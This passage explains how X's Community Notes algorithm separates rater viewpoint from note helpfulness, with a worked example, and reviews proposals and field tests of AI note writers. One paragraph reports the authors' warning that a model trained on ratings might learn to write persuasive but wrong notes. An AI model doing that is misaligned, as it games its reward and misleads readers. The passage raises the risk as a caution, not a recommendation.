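Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, handles disagreement in another way. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the algorithm:

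predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

The algorithm estimates all these terms from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that a negative viewpoint corresponds closely to the political left and a positive one to the right.

Suppose the overall average is 0.4. A left-leaning note has a viewpoint of −0.4 and a right-leaning note has one of +0.4, and both have a helpfulness of 0. A third note has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.4. The formula predicts these ratings:

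| Rater | Leniency | Viewpoint | Left-leaning note | Right-leaning note | Neutral, helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Generous | +0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Left-wing partisan | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right-wing partisan | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The generous rater scores every note 0.2 higher than the typical rater. The partisans score some notes higher and others lower, but their average over the three notes is 0.53, the same as the typical rater's. A method that estimates only leniency would therefore not distinguish them from the typical rater.

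The viewpoint term also corrects for who happens to rate a note. If 80% of the raters are left-wing partisans and 20% are right-wing partisans, the left-leaning note averages 0.64 and the right-leaning one 0.16. The algorithm attributes this difference to viewpoint and gives both notes a helpfulness of 0.

This works for values that affect a person's ratings of many notes, but it doesn't recognise special knowledge. If one doctor rates a popular note about a drug as unhelpful because it is wrong, neither leniency nor viewpoint predicts that rating, so it looks like noise. The algorithm also doesn't protect every minority. If it estimated raters' viewpoints from their reactions to college advice, it could attribute lower-income students' support for an answer that mentions the Pell Grant to their viewpoint, and give the answer little credit for helpfulness.

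The algorithm also needs many ratings per note. It shrinks each note's estimated helpfulness towards 0, most strongly when the note has few ratings. Li and Bakker's study covered 108,169 ratings of 2,946 notes, about 37 per note. Such an algorithm could hardly separate viewpoint from helpfulness with only three ratings per response, as in HelpSteer2.

### Community ratings as a reward

Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using these ratings to train AI models to write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a note. The algorithm would then calculate a helpfulness score from the predicted ratings and use it as the reward. A note that only one side liked would get a low reward, however enthusiastic that side was.

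They warn that a model might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, since raters can't check everything. It might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. They also propose letting raters explain their verdicts in free text, which could help a model revise a note at once and serve as training data later. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test any of this.

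Li and Bakker tested an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The writer used web searches and prompts that they had refined over about a month, so the test shows how raters respond to AI notes but not whether the proposed training works. They compared its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning raters favored them by a similar amount. For right-leaning raters, the estimated advantage was only about 0.01.

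X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The AI notes usually appeared later and had a median of 22 ratings instead of 51, so shrinkage lowered their scores more. When Li and Bakker recalculated helpfulness using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

X's own system comes closer to the proposal. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that uses two models, one of them a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. That training didn't necessarily use the helpfulness score as a reward, but the system does use past ratings to select notes. Each model drafts up to three notes, and another model, trained on raters' verdicts and the reasons they ticked, picks the best.

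In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published as helpful. It also chooses posts where a note is likely to succeed, rejects weak drafts and deletes notes that start to do badly, so these figures don't show how much the extra training contributed, or whether training on ratings from both sides makes notes more accurate as well as more widely acceptable.
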